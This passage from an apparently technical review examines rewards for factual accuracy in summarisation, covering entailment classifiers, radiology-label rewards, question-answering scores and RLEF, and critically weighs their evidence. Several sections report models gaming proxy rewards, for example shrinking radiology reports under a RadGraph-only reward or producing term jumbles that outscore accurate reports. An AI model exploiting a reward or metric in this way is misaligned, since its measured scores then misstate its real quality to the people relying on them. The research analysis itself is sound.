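On its own, Entail barely changed ROUGE-1 but produced the highest METEOR score. METEOR weights recall more than precision, so somewhat longer summaries would produce this pattern, although better paraphrasing could too. Adding Entail to the ROUGE-L reward raised ROUGE-1 by 0.38 points. Adding it to ROUGESal raised ROUGE-1 by only 0.07, so ROUGESal alone already gave most of the final model's advantage in word overlap.

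The gains were larger on DUC-2002, the smaller set of news articles, without any further training. ROUGE-1 was 35.50 for the starting model, 35.97 with the ROUGE-L reward and 38.95 with ROUGESal and Entail. Pasunuru and Bansal took this as evidence that the model had learned transferable skills in judging importance and entailment. But a higher overlap score is weak evidence of skill in entailment, especially as they did not test either new reward by itself on these articles, and Jiang and Bansal had made similar gains there with a ROUGE-L reward and no entailment term.

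The entailment scores are more direct evidence. The average probability that the reference entailed a generated sentence was 27.21% for the starting model, 28.23% with the ROUGE-L reward and 28.98% with the Entail reward. The Entail model's lead over the other two is statistically significant, but the ROUGE-L reward, which does not measure entailment, was enough for more than half of the 1.77-point gain. The Entail model was also trained on the same kind of score, so the results show that training improved the proxy reward, not that accuracy improved. Pasunuru and Bansal mention that scores with the article as premise followed a similar trend, which would be better evidence, but they give no figures.

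Pasunuru and Bansal checked ROUGESal separately by measuring the share of answers to CNN/DailyMail's original fill-in-the-blank questions that appeared in the summaries. This share rose from 59.36% for the starting model to 64.66% with ROUGESal. They ran no comparable check on entailment.

The Entail model scored higher than the starting model while copying slightly less of the article. Of its four-word sequences, 10.26% were new, compared with 8.81% for the starting model. Both figures are low, which may be why systems of this type made few errors to begin with.

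In the human evaluation, Mechanical Turk raters compared 100 summaries by the final model, trained with ROUGESal and Entail, with summaries by the original pointer-generator network. They preferred the new model by 55 to 34 for relevance, with 11 ties, and by 54 to 33 for readability, with 13 ties. The original network had no reward training and the new model had two rewards, so the result cannot show what the entailment reward contributed. "Relevance" also combined containing the important information, being correct and avoiding repetition. A rater might have chosen the new summary for its coverage even if it was no more accurate. A year later, Falke and colleagues also concluded that the experiments had not evaluated whether the method made summaries more correct.

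Fabbri and colleagues collected expert ratings of the system, which scored 4.82 out of 5 for consistency with the article, compared with 4.65 for the pointer-generator network. But they do not specify which combination of rewards the rated version used, and Jiang and Bansal's system scored higher still without an entailment reward. The ratings are equally compatible with a small benefit from Entail and with no benefit.

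### Entailment by a single source sentence

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Ensure the Correctness of the Summary*, avoided the problem of long premises by condensing a single sentence into a headline, so the source itself could be the premise. In one of their examples, an ordinary model summarised a report that France had won a fencing title as "canada wins women 's epee team event".

Their reward was the probability that the source entails the generated headline, capped at the probability that it entails the reference. The cap can hide real differences in how well the source supports different headlines. If the source entails the reference with a probability of only 0.2, headlines with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 both receive a reward of 0.2.

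The program made altered versions of each reference summary, chose among them with a preference for higher rewards, and trained the model to reproduce the chosen versions. This method was not a policy gradient. The model also learned to classify entailment, using the same component that read the source sentences.

Five postgraduates then judged whether headlines for 500 source sentences contained wrong information, a direct test that Pasunuru and Bansal had not run. The basic model's headlines were correct in 60.6% of cases. Adding a filter that selects the relevant parts of the source raised this to 69.4%, and adding both kinds of entailment training raised it to 74.2%. The entailment training therefore produced 24 more correct headlines out of 500, a smaller gain than the filter's. The reward and the second task were added together, so their effects cannot be separated. The result is still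 evidence that training with entailment can reduce errors that people notice.

Li and colleagues also found that one of their system's headlines was correct but nearly useless. The source was about a taxi driver in Queens who never thought of keeping the diamond rings that a passenger had left in his trunk. The system's headline stated only that diamond rings had been found in a suitcase. The source entails this headline, but the headline omits the driver. Li and colleagues suggested adding a ROUGE-2 reward to recover such details.

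## A fact-extraction reward for radiology reports: Zhang et al. (2020) and its successors

Pasunuru and Bansal had to rely on classifiers that often misjudged news summaries. Zhang, Merck and colleagues avoided this problem in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (preprint 2019, ACL 2020) by working on chest X-ray reports, where a simple program can list the most important facts. Their reward measures whether a generated summary reports the same medical conditions as a radiologist's own summary. They called the work the first attempt to optimise a summariser directly for factual correctness, although Pasunuru and Bansal's entailment reward had much the same aim.

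### Why radiology suits the method

*Automated Radiology Report Generation* (Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main parts of a radiology report. The findings section covers everything the radiologist observed in the images, and the impression is a concise diagnosis that guides treatment. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to write the impression from the findings, so the findings section is the source and the radiologist's own impression is the reference.

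Much of a chest X-ray report concerns whether each of a few conditions is present, whereas a news article can state almost any kind of fact. An earlier radiology system was unusable in practice because about 30% of its summaries contained factual errors or inconsistencies.

One report in the paper mentions a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs). The radiologist's impression was "pneumothorax is seen. bilateral pleural effusions continue." A summary that begins "no pneumothorax is observed" and otherwise repeats the impression scores 0.77 on ROUGE-L. A correct but wordier summary, "pneumothorax is observed on radiograph. bilateral pleural effusions continue to be seen", scores 0.44.

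### From a summary to a score

The reward uses the CheXpert labeler, a program that parses each sentence and applies hand-written rules to decide which of 14 observations the text reports. Zhang and colleagues dropped the rare and ambiguous ones. For reports from Stanford's hospital this left nine: cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), airspace opacity, edema, consolidation, pneumonia, atelectasis (partial lung collapse), pneumothorax, pleural effusion and "no finding". Each gets a 1 if the summary reports it and a 0 if not, and the reward is

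factual accuracy = number of labels that match the reference's labels / total number of labels.

Here is the calculation for the pneumothorax example, with the ROUGE-L scores from the paper:

| Summary | Pneumothorax | Pleural effusion | Other seven labels | Factual accuracy | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 1 | all 0 | – | – |
| False | 0 | 1 | all 0 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Correct | 1 | 1 | all 0 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 0.44 |

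The factual reward scores the correct summary higher, but only by 0.11, because the conditions that neither summary mentions count as matches. ROUGE-L scores the false summary higher by 0.33. Adding the two scores with equal weights, as Zhang and colleagues did in their main system, gives 1.66 for the false summary and 1.44 for the correct one. The usual ROUGE-L formula, applied to the words as printed, gives 0.80 and 0.63, and the false summary still has the higher total. Word overlap can therefore outweigh the factual reward even in the case that motivates it.

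The reward penalises missing a condition as much as inventing one, so a policy maximises its expected reward by reporting a condition whenever the reference is more likely than not to include it. A doctor might want a lower threshold for a dangerous condition such as a pneumothorax.

Like Pasunuru and Bansal's, the reward also has the weakness of comparing the summary with the reference rather than the source. The labeler was built for impressions and was less accurate on findings sections, which radiologists write in a different style. In one case, the findings described three X-rays taken in sequence, and the radiologist's impression covered only an increased opacity in the last. The system without reward training wrote that cardiomegaly, effusion and edema were unchanged. The findings support all three statements, but each counts as an error because the impression leaves it out.

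### The three-part loss

Zhang and colleagues started from a pointer-generator network with ordinary next-token training and continued with

L = 0.97 × L_ROUGE + 0.97 × L_fact + 0.03 × L_ml.

The first two terms are self-critical losses, and the third is the next-token loss, included to keep the summaries fluent, as in Paulus and colleagues' mixed loss. L_fact is zero whenever the sampled and greedy summaries match the reference on the same number of labels, so rewording a summary without changing its diagnoses doesn't affect this term. One additional correct label raises the factual reward by 0.11, which would be a sizeable difference in ROUGE-L.

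### Why the evaluation uses F1

Accuracy is a misleading measure over a whole test set. If 3% of reports mention a condition, a model that always reports it as absent is 97% accurate but has an F1 score of zero, because it never finds a case. F1 combines precision (the share of reported cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that the model reports). For evaluation, Zhang and colleagues calculated F1 for each condition across all test reports and averaged the results. This average, which they called factual F1, gives rare conditions the same weight as common ones.

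Zhang et al. trained and tested separate models on about 131,000 reports from Stanford and 140,000 from Rhode Island Hospital, testing each model on later reports than those used to train it.

| Training | Stanford ROUGE-L | Stanford factual F1 | Rhode Island ROUGE-L | Rhode Island factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token only | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| ROUGE reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
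| Factual reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| Both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

The factual reward raised factual F1 the most at both hospitals. With both rewards, the Stanford model improved by 13.4 points on pneumothorax and 12.5 on edema, but by only 0.2 on pneumonia. When the team repeated the training from different starting points, the gains on individual conditions changed considerably, but the overall gain stayed about the same.

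### Why word overlap helped

The ROUGE reward alone gained 7.3 points at Stanford and 4.0 at Rhode Island, compared with 10.0 and 6.1 for the factual reward. Zhang and colleagues found this the most surprising result, given ROUGE's poor record as a measure of correctness. Their stopping rule may have helped the ROUGE model, because they stopped training every model when the average of ROUGE and factual F1 on held-out reports was highest. The factual score therefore influenced which version of the ROUGE model they tested.

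Zhang et al.'s own explanation concerns generic summaries. The sentence "no significant interval change", meaning no important change since the last scan, is true of many patients, so it is a safe guess for a model trained on next-token prediction. It appeared in 34% of the summaries from the model without a reward, 24% of those from the model with both rewards and 17% of the radiologists' impressions. For a patient with worsening edema and small effusions, the sentence was correct on only three of the nine labels. It also shares few words with an impression that lists those conditions, so a ROUGE reward discourages it too. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how often the sentence appeared in summaries from the model trained on ROUGE alone.

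### The radiologists' verdict

Two board-certified radiologists ranked summaries of 50 Stanford reports without knowing the source of each summary. For factual correctness and completeness, they preferred the model trained with both rewards in 31% of comparisons and the model trained without a reward in 14%, with the rest tied. They preferred the model without a reward for fluency, by 33% to 7%, but the model with both rewards for overall quality, by 48% to 28%.

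This is better evidence than Pasunuru and Bansal had, because experts judged correctness separately from style. But the question they answered combined correctness with completeness, so a summary could win by mentioning more conditions, even if it made no fewer false statements. The radiologists also never saw summaries from the model trained on ROUGE alone, so their verdict supports reward training in general but cannot show what the factual reward added.

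Against the radiologists' own impressions, the model won 23% of comparisons on correctness and lost 28%.

### What the labels leave out

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their method depends on an external program to extract facts. Such a program is easy enough to write for a small set of conditions, but they had no solution for news or other open domains. Theirs was rule-based, and they expected a statistical one to be more robust.

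Even a perfect labeler of this kind would miss many errors. "Small left pleural effusion" and "large right pleural effusion" would get the same label, and so would "pneumonia" and "possible pneumonia", because Zhang and colleagues counted uncertain conditions as present. Sloan and colleagues cite a finding that 35% of radiology reports contain expressions of uncertainty.

Much stronger models still have trouble with details like these. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) found that models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rephrased impressions for patients faithfully and with few hallucinations, but the models it tested missed descriptive words, anatomical details and expressions of confidence more often than the names of diseases.

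### Entities and relations

Later work mostly turned to the harder task of writing the report from the X-ray itself. The source is then an image, so a text-based reward has to compare the generated report with the radiologist's.

In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020) replaced the fixed list of conditions with a program that picks out any disease or body part named in a text. Their entity reward is the F1 score between the terms in the generated report and those in the reference. It ignores negation, so "pleural effusion" counts as a match even if one report says the effusion has grown and the other says there is none.

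Their second reward adds an entailment classifier to catch such cases. It compares the sentence containing each term with the most similar sentence in the other report, and the term loses its credit if the two contradict. An existing medical classifier was only 53.3% accurate on pairs of radiology sentences. Adding 6,000 automatically labelled pairs to its training data raised its accuracy to 77.8%.

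Miura and colleagues combined each factual reward with BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words and so gives credit for synonyms. They measured clinical accuracy on five conditions with CheXbert, a neural successor to the CheXpert labeler. These are the results on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital:

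| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token only | 48.9 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| BERTScore | 46.3 | 67.5 | 54.9 |
| BERTScore and entities | 46.3 | 73.2 | 56.7 |
| BERTScore and entities with entailment | 50.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 |

The entailment check raised precision by 4.0 points and lowered recall by 8.1, leaving F1 unchanged. BERTScore, a general measure of similarity, accounted for 10.2 of the 12.0 points gained over next-token training. ROUGE had also accounted for most of the gain in Zhang et al.

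Two radiologists compared 100 pairs of reports. They preferred the new system's report in 36.5% of comparisons and the older system's in 12.0%, and saw no difference in the remaining 51.5%. To save money, Miura and colleagues included only the version trained with BERTScore, so the radiologists did not judge reports from a system trained with either factual reward.

*Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) handles negation within the extraction step. It uses RadGraph, a set of 500 annotated reports. Radiologists marked each body part and observation, labelled the observations as present, absent or uncertain, and linked related terms. A language model trained on these reports converts a new report into a graph of labelled terms and the links between them. "No pneumothorax" yields the pair (pneumothorax,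 absent), which does not match (pneumothorax, present).

They tried three F1 rewards based on these graphs. Rewarding matches in terms and their labels gave a CheXbert F1 of 59.4, compared with 44.8 for next-token training. Also requiring agreement on whether each term had any link raised the score to 62.2. Requiring the exact link lowered it to 51.4, probably because the model got only about a fifth of these links right and received little credit for partly correct ones.

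On its own, the reward encourages ungrammatical strings of medical terms, so Delbrouck and colleagues gave BERTScore the same weight and kept a small next-token term. As another side effect, their best model stopped reporting uncertainty. It correctly reproduced none of the observations that the RadGraph language model labelled as uncertain in the radiologists' reports, and stated 30% of them as definitely present or definitely absent. Two radiologists, shown the X-rays for up to 100 cases, still preferred its reports on average to those from Miura and colleagues' entailment version. The two systems used different networks, so the reward may not explain the whole preference.

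### Clinical rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems apply GRPO to large models that take both images and text. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained one such model with four different rewards. These include RadCliQ, which combines BERTScore, CheXbert and RadGraph scores, and GLEU, which measures word overlap.

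| Reward | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 19.0 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 57.0 | 25.8 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 56.5 | 23.9 | 206 |
| GLEU | 56.0 | 25.3 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 alone | 34.1 | 20.1 | 93 |

With RadGraph F1 as the only reward, reports shrank to less than half their length and named far fewer of the right conditions. Gundersen and colleagues call this reward hacking. Even RadGraph F1 rose less than it did under the other rewards, perhaps because training used a strict version of the score and evaluation used a more lenient one. GLEU contains no medical knowledge but did almost as well as the clinical composite, though all these measurements are automatic.

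In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) chose BLEU-4, a word-overlap measure that counts matching sequences of up to four words, over CheXpert F1 and RadGraph F1 as the reward. With CheXpert F1, training collapsed early because the scores of reports sampled for the same X-ray varied too much. RadGraph F1 was steadier but could score nonsense above a good report. A jumble beginning "lungs lungs clear clear" scored 0.750, while a well-written, accurate report scored 0.500. Training with BLEU-4 raised CheXpert F1 from 0.474 to 0.506, compared with 0.480 for the RadGraph reward.

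They also found that, before training, BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1 agreed on whether a sampled report was better or worse than its group's average for 75.6% of samples. Radiologists use many stock phrases, so a report with the right diagnoses often matches the reference report's wording too. News writers vary their wording more, so the result may not carry over to news.

Clinical scores can also move in opposite directions. *SDR* (2026), a study of rewards based on distances between sets, reports that one reward raised a small model's CheXbert F1 on impressions from 0.755 to 0.778 but cut its RadGraph F1 from 0.224 to 0.160. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained with a factual reward but no location reward performed worse than a model trained with neither. The model could earn the factual reward by describing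 a finding correctly but attaching it to the wrong region of the image.

Other designs address the limits of the original method. *RadAgent* (2026), a system for chest CT scans, adds a second score to an F1 over 18 fixed labels. A language model extracts every abnormal finding from the generated and reference reports, and the score measures how well the two sets of findings match, counting full and partial matches separately. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) gives users a setting that trades precision against recall, so they can choose reports that miss fewer conditions but contain more false alarms.

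At Microsoft Research, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, trained first on a composite like RadCliQ and then added a reward based on the number of clinical errors that a language model found when comparing the report with the reference:

error reward = 1 / (number of errors + 1).

Correcting the only error in a report raises this reward from 0.5 to 1, while reducing four errors to three raises it from 0.20 to 0.25. Without this term, the number of errors fluctuated during training without steadily falling. Liu and colleagues added a KL penalty at this stage to keep the policy from over-optimising for the language model's assessment.

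Four radiologists then rated the reports against the X-rays. They gave the system 4.32 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.88 for MedVersa, an earlier medical model, and 3.77 for GPT-5. The new system averaged 2.49 total errors and GPT-5 averaged 2.58, a much smaller difference. The radiologists did not rate the same model before reward training, so their scores cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the specialised training data.

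Six physicians in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) compared generated reports with radiologists' own, without knowing which was which. Their overall votes were almost evenly split, slightly favouring the generated reports, but they looked at only ten X-rays.

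## Rewards computed by asking questions about the summary (2019 to 2021)

News has no equivalent of the fixed list of conditions behind the radiology reward, so several teams drew the points to check from the texts themselves. One program writes questions about a text, another looks for the answers in a second text, and the reward depends on how well the answers agree.

### Support and coverage

Which text the questions come from matters a great deal. Suppose an article reads, "The museum in Delft will close on Monday for repairs to its roof. The city will pay." The summary reads, "The museum in Delft will close on Monday, and its director will resign."

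| Question | Written from | Answer in article | Answer in summary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the museum? | both texts | Delft | Delft | 1 |
| When will it close? | both texts | Monday | Monday | 1 |
| Who will resign? | summary | none | its director | 0 |
| What needs repairs? | article | its roof | none | 0 |
| Who will pay? | article | the city | none | 0 |

The three questions from the summary test support, or whether the article backs up the summary's claims, and the summary scores 2/3. The four questions from the article test coverage, and the summary scores 2/4. Deleting the invented resignation raises support to 2/2 but leaves coverage at 2/4. Changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" lowers both scores. So a coverage reward can penalise a summary for contradicting the article on a point covered by a question, but not for adding claims that aren't in the article.

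Human ratings show the same split. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS, a support score whose questions come from the summary. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) compared QAGS with an earlier coverage score on summaries rated by Fabbri and colleagues' experts. QAGS had a correlation of 0.20 with the experts' consistency ratings and 0.09 with their relevance ratings. The coverage score had correlations of 0.08 with consistency and 0.26 with relevance.

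### Questions from the article: Scialom et al. (2019)

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) introduced that coverage score and used it as a reward in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*. Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, had already rewarded an extractive system for picking passages that helped to fill in blanks in a human-written summary. Scialom and colleagues applied the idea to abstractive summaries and took the questions from the article, so the reward needed no human-written summary.

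Each question is a sentence with a name blanked out. A version of BERT trained on SQuAD predicts the missing name from the generated summary. The answer overlap score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, and the confidence score is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

To compare these scores with human judgement, they reused the readability and relevance ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected for three kinds of summary.

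| Score | Correlation with readability | Correlation with relevance |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Answer overlap, questions from article | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Confidence, questions from reference | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Confidence, questions from article | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Confidence with questions from the article did best on both, though a correlation of 0.3 is still weak. Part of its lead may have little to do with content, because a third of the summaries came from the reward-only model, which produced broken-off sentences, and a question-answering model is likely to be less confident on fragments.

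Scialom and colleagues then fitted a formula to the ratings, aiming to predict the geometric mean of readability and relevance. The best combination was

learned reward = 0.8576 × ROUGE-L + 2.274 × confidence + 0.6413 × answer overlap,

with both question-based scores computed from the article. They trained models with this reward, with an equally weighted version of it, and with ROUGE-L alone.

They kept the mixed loss of Paulus and colleagues and tried two values of γ, the weight on the reward term. For the question-based rewards, 0.5 worked better than the earlier 0.9984. Lowering γ to 0.5 raises the weight of the next-token term from 0.0016 to 0.5, which is evidence against their interpretation that a better reward doesn't need next-token training to keep summaries readable. If the sampled and greedy summaries differ by 0.2 in reward, the reward term acts on each token about 125 times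 as strongly as the next-token term when γ is 0.9984, and only a fifth as strongly when γ is 0.5.

Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 new CNN/DailyMail articles:

| Training | ROUGE-L | Confidence | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token only | 37.44 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.60 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Equal weights | 38.33 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
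| Learned weights | 37.94 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Learned weights, plus test articles without references | 37.96 | 42.14 | 6.89 | 6.80 |

The ROUGE-L reward again severely reduced readability, even more than in the original experiment. The question-based rewards made summaries more relevant, and readability hardly changed with the learned weights. Scialom and colleagues don't give the value of γ for the ROUGE-L model, so a weaker next-token term may explain some of the gap between that model and the others.

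The learned formula, which was fitted to human ratings, gives the equal-weights and learned-weights models almost the same score (136.43 and 136.40), but raters scored them a full point apart on readability.

Because the reward needs no reference summaries, the model in the last row of the table could train on the articles it would later summarise, which made up half of its training data. Raters found its summaries the most relevant of those from the trained models. A newsroom could train a model on its own archive in the same way. However, the raters judged only readability and relevance, so the experiment supports using the reward to improve coverage but doesn't show how it affects faithfulness.

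Coverage is sometimes the goal. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model that summarises a learner's past answers, and rewards it according to how accurately a second model can predict the learner's responses from that summary.

### Questions from the reference

Gunasekara and colleagues (2021), in *Using Question Answering Rewards to Improve Abstractive Summarization*, compared the generated summary with the reference using two sets of questions. Questions from the reference test how much of it the summary covers, and questions from the summary test whether the reference supports it. The second set penalises invented claims, which Scialom and colleagues' reward could not do, but it also penalises true details that are missing from the reference, as Pasunuru and Bansal's entailment reward does.

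Huang, Wu and Wang (2020), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward*, made multiple-choice questions from the reference summary by removing either a verb or its subject and object. When the subject and object are removed from "Federal Reserve increases interest rates", the options include the correct pair and the same pair in reverse order, so the question tests who did what to whom. A question-answering model reads the generated summary and assigns a probability to each option. The reward is ROUGE plus 0.05 times the average probability of the correct options. If the reference contains unsupported details, this reward can encourage the summary to repeat them.

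Three people checked summaries of 100 New York Times articles. Compared with a simpler model trained on ROUGE alone, the new system took facts out of context less often (14% of summaries against 26%) and deleted or substituted important parts less often (9% against 22%). But 23% of its summaries contained material that was not in the article, against 9% for the simpler model. The new system had an extra component that read a graph of the article's facts, so the reward may not have caused any of these differences.

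Still, there is good reason to suspect it. Of the human-written summaries, 21% also contained outside material, such as "Massachusetts" where the article had only "Boston". A summary that adds "Massachusetts" is rewarded by a question about it. Huang, Wu and Wang found that summaries with such additions tended to score slightly higher on their questions, while summaries with the other two kinds of error scored lower.

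*Reinforcement Learning for Abstractive Question Summarization with Question-aware Semantic Rewards* (Yadav, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) is about reducing the long messages people write to health websites to short questions. Two classifiers identify the type of question (such as dosage or treatment) and its medical focus. The rewards are F1 scores for agreement with the reference, and no question answering is involved. In one example, a person wrote at length about the cost of bromocriptine and asked who makes it. The model without rewards produced "what is bromocriptine?", while the model with both rewards produced a question about which company makes it and how much it costs.

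Two experts examined 50 outputs from the main dataset. On average, they judged 25 to be fully factually consistent without the rewards and 38 with both rewards. They checked whether the key medical terms were present, so this too mostly measures coverage.

### QUALS: Nan et al. (2021)

Nan, dos Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization via Question Answering*, wanted to train a model on how well the article supports its summaries, measured by generating questions from the summary and answering them from the article. QAGS measures this, but it is slow because it has to find possible answers in the summary, write questions for them, and then answer every question twice. Scoring six sampled summaries for each CNN/DailyMail training article would have taken 584 days on one GPU.

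Their cheaper score, QUALS, uses a single model that writes a question and its answer together. It generates 60 pairs from the summary and keeps those whose answer appears there, at most one for each answer. It then calculates how probable the same pairs would be if the model had read the article instead:

QUALS = average over pairs of [ log p(pair | article) − log p(pair | summary) ],

where each log-probability is an average per token. No second model has to answer anything, and the score runs about 55 times as fast as QAGS.

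In one example, a summary gave the flight number of a crashed AirAsia plane as 4U 9525, which belonged to a Germanwings plane. The question-answer pair about the flight number scored −2.615, meaning its tokens were on average about 7% as probable given the article as given the summary. The pair about the airline scored −0.054, or about 95%. The average of the two scores is −1.33.

Nan and colleagues first tried QUALS as a reward for REINFORCE. After a few hundred updates the summaries became unintelligible, and the program could no longer write meaningful questions about them. Nan and colleagues do not mention using the usual safeguards, a next-token loss or a KL penalty, so the trial gives little evidence of how the reward would work with them.

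They switched to contrastive training, which makes good examples more probable and bad ones less probable. The good examples were the reference summaries with the highest QUALS scores, and the bad ones were the model's own lowest-scoring samples. They kept only articles that had one of each, so that training always compared a good and a bad summary of the same text. This left 48,809 of the 287,112 CNN/DailyMail articles and 6,492 of the 203,540 XSum articles. Using human-written text as the good examples kept training stable, and the filter removed many references with unsupported details.

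| Dataset and training | QAGS | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, next-token only | 29.77 | 23.64 | 36.97 |
| XSum, good examples only | 31.92 | 22.68 | 36.83 |
| XSum, good and bad examples | 34.36 | 22.42 | 36.47 |
| CNN/DailyMail, next-token only | 82.84 | 68.33 | 41.18 |
| CNN/DailyMail, good examples only | 83.84 | 69.40 | 41.47 |
| CNN/DailyMail, good and bad examples | 84.75 | 72.83 | 41.17 |

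About half of the gain in QAGS came from the good examples alone, which provided more next-token training on better references. Choosing the examples by ROUGE instead of QUALS lowered QAGS on both datasets.

QAGS is not an independent check, because QUALS approximates it. FactCC, a classifier that predicts whether a source supports a claim, also shows an improvement on CNN/DailyMail but a small decline on XSum. Nan and colleagues discounted the XSum result because FactCC classifies only 21% of the XSum reference summaries as supported, and they thought this showed that it does not work on abstractive summaries. But Maynez and colleagues' annotators had found hallucinations in 77% of XSum references, so 21% may be close to the correct figure.

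The human evaluation is more persuasive. Trained annotators compared 100 pairs of summaries from each dataset. They judged the new model's summary more factual in 18 XSum pairs and less factual in 9, while for CNN/DailyMail the counts were 18 and 7. They saw no difference in the rest. If the two models were equally faithful, a combined split as uneven as 36 to 16 would occur less than 1% of the time. Unlike the raters in Scialom and colleagues' study, these annotators judged faithfulness separately. They also preferred the new summaries for informativeness.

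Nan and colleagues' comparison does not control for copying, so the gain could still come from summaries that copy more of the source. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) reports that such summaries tend to be more faithful, and that recent methods for improving faithfulness did not consistently beat a simple model that copied as much as they did.

### Wrong answers and missing questions

Question-based scores reward copying too. Wang and colleagues expected extractive summaries to get nearly perfect QAGS scores, since questions can almost always be answered the same way from the article as from sentences copied out of it. A correct paraphrase can score badly. In one of their examples, the answer to where some birds were found was "six separate catacombs" based on the article and "ancient Egypt" based on the summary. Both were right, but they scored zero because they have no word in common.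 Newer checkers have the same problem. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia tested five leading factuality metrics on 11 datasets and found that they disagreed with one another and were biased against heavily paraphrased text.

Wang and colleagues also checked 400 questions about XSum summaries by hand. Nearly 9% of the questions were nonsensical, and for 32.5% the program gave a wrong answer from the article when a right one may have been available. Averaging over more questions raised the correlation with human judgements on CNN/DailyMail from 0.42 with five questions per summary to 0.55 with twenty. But each extra question adds computation, which is a serious drawback when training requires scoring several samples.

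Question-based scores take a lot of work to compute, but a failed question was supposed to show which phrase in the summary was wrong. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett tested this in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* and found that two of the best question-based scores located errors less well than simply checking whether each word of the summary appeared in the article.

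The questions repeat the summary's mistakes. One article described a collection of matchbox labels, and the summary added that the writer had been collecting them "for the past 15 years". To check the phrase "matchbox labels", the program generated a question about what the writer had been collecting for 15 years. The article didn't answer that question, so the program marked the correct phrase as an error. Questions written by people did no better, because short ones were often too vague to have a single answer and long ones repeated more of the summary's errors.

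Flagging the wrong phrase matters less when the reward gives the whole summary one score, because the summary does contain an error and its score drops whichever phrase the program flags. It would matter for a reward that scored each phrase separately.

These programs miss other errors entirely because they ask only about names and noun phrases, and about 26% of the wrong words in Kamoi and colleagues' data lay outside these. If a summary wrongly says that the Delft museum opens on Monday, the program may ask only where the museum is and what day the article mentions, and both answers will match. A policy trained on such a score is not rewarded for getting the verb right.

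Kamoi and colleagues recommended entailment classifiers over question-based scores. The question-based scores that were best at judging whole summaries used long questions containing most of a summary sentence, and answering such a question is close to deciding whether the article entails that sentence. In 2023, Roit and colleagues used entailment as their reward and a question-based score, Q2, as an independent check.

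## An entailment reward computed against the source: Roit et al. (2023)

Pasunuru and Bansal tried using the article as the premise for their entailment reward, but chose the reference instead because their classifier did worse with long premises. By 2022, much larger classifiers could process a whole article. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used one to reward a summariser for writing what the article entails. Their method, reinforcement learning from entailment feedback (RLEF), raised the share of summaries that human raters found fully supported from 27.3% to 56.6%. However, the classifier accepted 94.7% of the RLEF model's summaries.

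The classifier came from *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 automatic measures of faithfulness. It is an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's language model T5, further trained on deliberately difficult entailment problems. *TRUE* reports how often each measure scores a supported text above an unsupported one, so guessing would give 50%. On two sets of XSum summaries with human labels, the classifier scored 77.9% and 83.8%. It was less accurate on sources longer than 200 words, but still scored above 82.5% on those over 500 words.

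### The reward and the cost of drifting

The policy earns nothing from the classifier until it writes the marker that ends the summary. It then receives log p, where p is the classifier's probability that the article entails the whole summary. Each token also carries a KL penalty for moving away from the anchor model, which is the summariser as it was before reward training. Over a full summary, this adds up to

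R = (1 − α) × log p − α × log( probability under the policy / probability under the anchor model ).

The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose a change of wording raises p from 0.2 to 0.9, which adds ln(0.9/0.2), or 1.50, to log p. With α at 0.1, the change adds 0.9 × 1.50 = 1.35 to the reward, and each nat of drift subtracts 0.1. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so one nat of drift makes the summary about 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the anchor model.) The improvement therefore offsets about 13.5 nats, enough to make a summary 750,000 times as likely. With α at 0.2, it offsets about 6 nats, or a factor of 400. Spread evenly over 20 tokens, this makes each token about twice as likely in the first case and 1.35 times as likely in the second.

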